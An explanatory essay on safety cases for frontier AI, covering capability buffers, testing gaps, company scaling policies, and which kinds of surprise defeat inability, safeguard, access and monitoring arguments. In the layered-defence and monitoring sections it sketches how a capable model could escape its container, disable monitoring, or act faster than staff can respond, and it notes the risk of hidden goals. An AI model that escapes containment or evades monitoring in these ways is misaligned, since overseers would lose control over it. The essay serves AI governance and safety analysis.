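Suppose a developer tests a model at 1 unit of effective compute, finds no dangerous abilities and plans the next test at 4 units. A dangerous ability then appears at 3 units, and nobody knows about it between 3 and 4 units. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the ability appears six months after the first test, and the second test comes about seven weeks later. If the developer stops training at 3.5 units, the second test never happens.

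A safety margin addresses this by requiring action before the ability arrives. With a sixfold buffer, the developer may continue only if it has good reason to believe the ability will not appear before 6 units. An ability that arrives at 3 units would fall inside the buffer, so the developer would have to add safeguards or stop at the first test. However, the developer can apply this rule only if it can estimate how far away the ability is, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that there may be no precursor to base an estimate on.

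Anthropic tried this approach. Its first safety policy, in 2023, specified a sixfold buffer. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The company had therefore relied on the absence of jumps in ability, an assumption that a buffer should make unnecessary.

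A margin also shrinks if the tests do not keep up with the AI systems. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes a mathematical model in which testers detect dangers reliably up to a certain level of ability. Beyond that level, their detection rate falls to 10% because they have not designed harder tests, and they underestimate the system's ability by a growing amount. A system could then cross a danger threshold while its test results still suggested a comfortable margin.

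A safety case can state how much change it allows for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case that allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and for additional training of up to 10% of the original compute. The forecast of improvement may still be wrong, but the safety claim expires once either allowance runs out, and the developer then has to write a new case.

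### What companies and the EU code require

Company policies have moved away from fixed numbers. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and required full testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of post-training improvements. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets no compute step or numerical buffer, but requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

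In the policy, the company says it cannot yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, with evidence suited to the model. This leaves room for better methods but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a developer has kept its commitments. A rule to test after each fourfold increase is crude, but anyone with the figures can check whether a developer has followed it.

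OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the best performance testers get from a model as a lower bound on what it can do. OpenAI also applies safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, for example by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. For each decision, the company records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Outside reviewers asked Google DeepMind to add something similar to its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

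The framework is also OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it complies partly by considering margins and foreseeable changes when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but it gives no number for either. Another company could apply the same code with wider or narrower margins.

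Rules about testing are of limited use if developers do not explain their results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, especially when a model has scored well on tests related to biological weapons or cyberattacks. It adds that the companies' tests do not bring out their models' full abilities, and that outsiders lack the information to judge how far the tests fall short.

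### Which surprise defeats which argument

Arguments that a model is safe differ in the surprises they can survive:

| Basis of the claim | What the developer has to show | Surprises that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the dangerous thing | An ability that testers missed or did not look for; a new ability in the next model |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusals and containment would prevent harm from a capable model | A new way around them; a danger that they do not cover |
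| Limited access | Only trustworthy people can use the model | Theft of the weights; harm that the model causes on its own; an equally capable model from another developer |
| Monitoring after release | Someone would notice harm in time to stop it | Harm that is fast, hidden or irreversible |

Inability is the most vulnerable of these, because all three kinds of surprise about abilities can defeat it. Some inability claims are still very secure. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, which cannot process audio because of how its developers designed and trained it. No prompt could change that, but few dangerous abilities depend on something so easy to check, so developers usually have to infer inability from tests.

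A safety argument based on safeguards does not assume that the model is incapable, so a hidden ability to design weapons would not defeat it if filters already blocked requests for help with them. Gaps in what the safeguards cover could defeat it. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

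Limiting access to a model reduces the number of people who could misuse its abilities, including any not yet discovered. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview. It does not protect against unexpected behaviour when the model is used inside the company, and it becomes less effective as other developers release comparable models.

Monitoring after release is the only one of the four that can reveal a danger nobody thought to test for, but it works only if people can respond in time. In its own research environments, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. An attack that takes ten minutes could be over before anyone acted. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot pause other people's copies.

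In August 2026, testing during development gave OpenAI early evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. Without waiting for conclusive evidence, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that the model met the threshold. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability, so the case for releasing it depended on safeguards.

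OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how developers can combine several kinds of protection. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. A single surprise can remove that independence. For example, a model that becomes much better at attacking software might both break out of its container and disable the monitoring, making the combined protection far weaker than calculated.

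Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to basing a safety case mainly on what testers find in a finished model. They point out that safety engineers rely on design decisions made throughout an aircraft's development, not only on the fact that it did not crash in tests. For AI, this would mean recording how the choice of data, training methods and design reduced each danger, then updating the case until the model is retired.

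Their advice would help with known hazards. It is harder to follow for emergent behaviour, because engineers can trace an aircraft's strength to its materials and structure, whereas AI developers often cannot trace an ability or disposition to a decision they made. OpenAI has nevertheless begun to move in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

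### Doubts about high assurance

Some safety researchers doubt that developers of very capable systems will produce high-assurance safety cases, which would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is very low. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, a risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No practical number of tests could show directly that a risk is below that threshold, so a developer would have to combine several arguments.

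Hidden goals make this especially difficult. Suppose that, after testing, a developer still estimates a 5% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe without safeguards, and the acceptable risk is 0.1%. The safeguards must reduce the risk fiftyfold, and the developer must have good evidence that they do. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that "emergent complexity" at each new level of ability makes it hard to bring them up to the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

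Security is a separate obstacle, because even a sound argument about access fails if someone steals the model. For AI systems that could automate research, Anthropic recommends protection against theft by the most capable states. It calls the projects it has started towards that goal "moonshot" research, which suggests that no solution exists yet.

Competition adds to the doubt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a developer who paused alone might let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic now promises to wait for a strong safety argument only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company will accept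 some delay, but a high-assurance case might take years.

In a related criticism, Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to documents written to confirm a decision already made.

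Anthropic's risk reports are a partial response to these doubts. In them, the company describes the risk that remains after its protections and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it, instead of having to argue that a model is safe. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose a similar one. The chief executive and another senior officer decide whether to proceed. If their reasoning depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and an independent trust must also approve.
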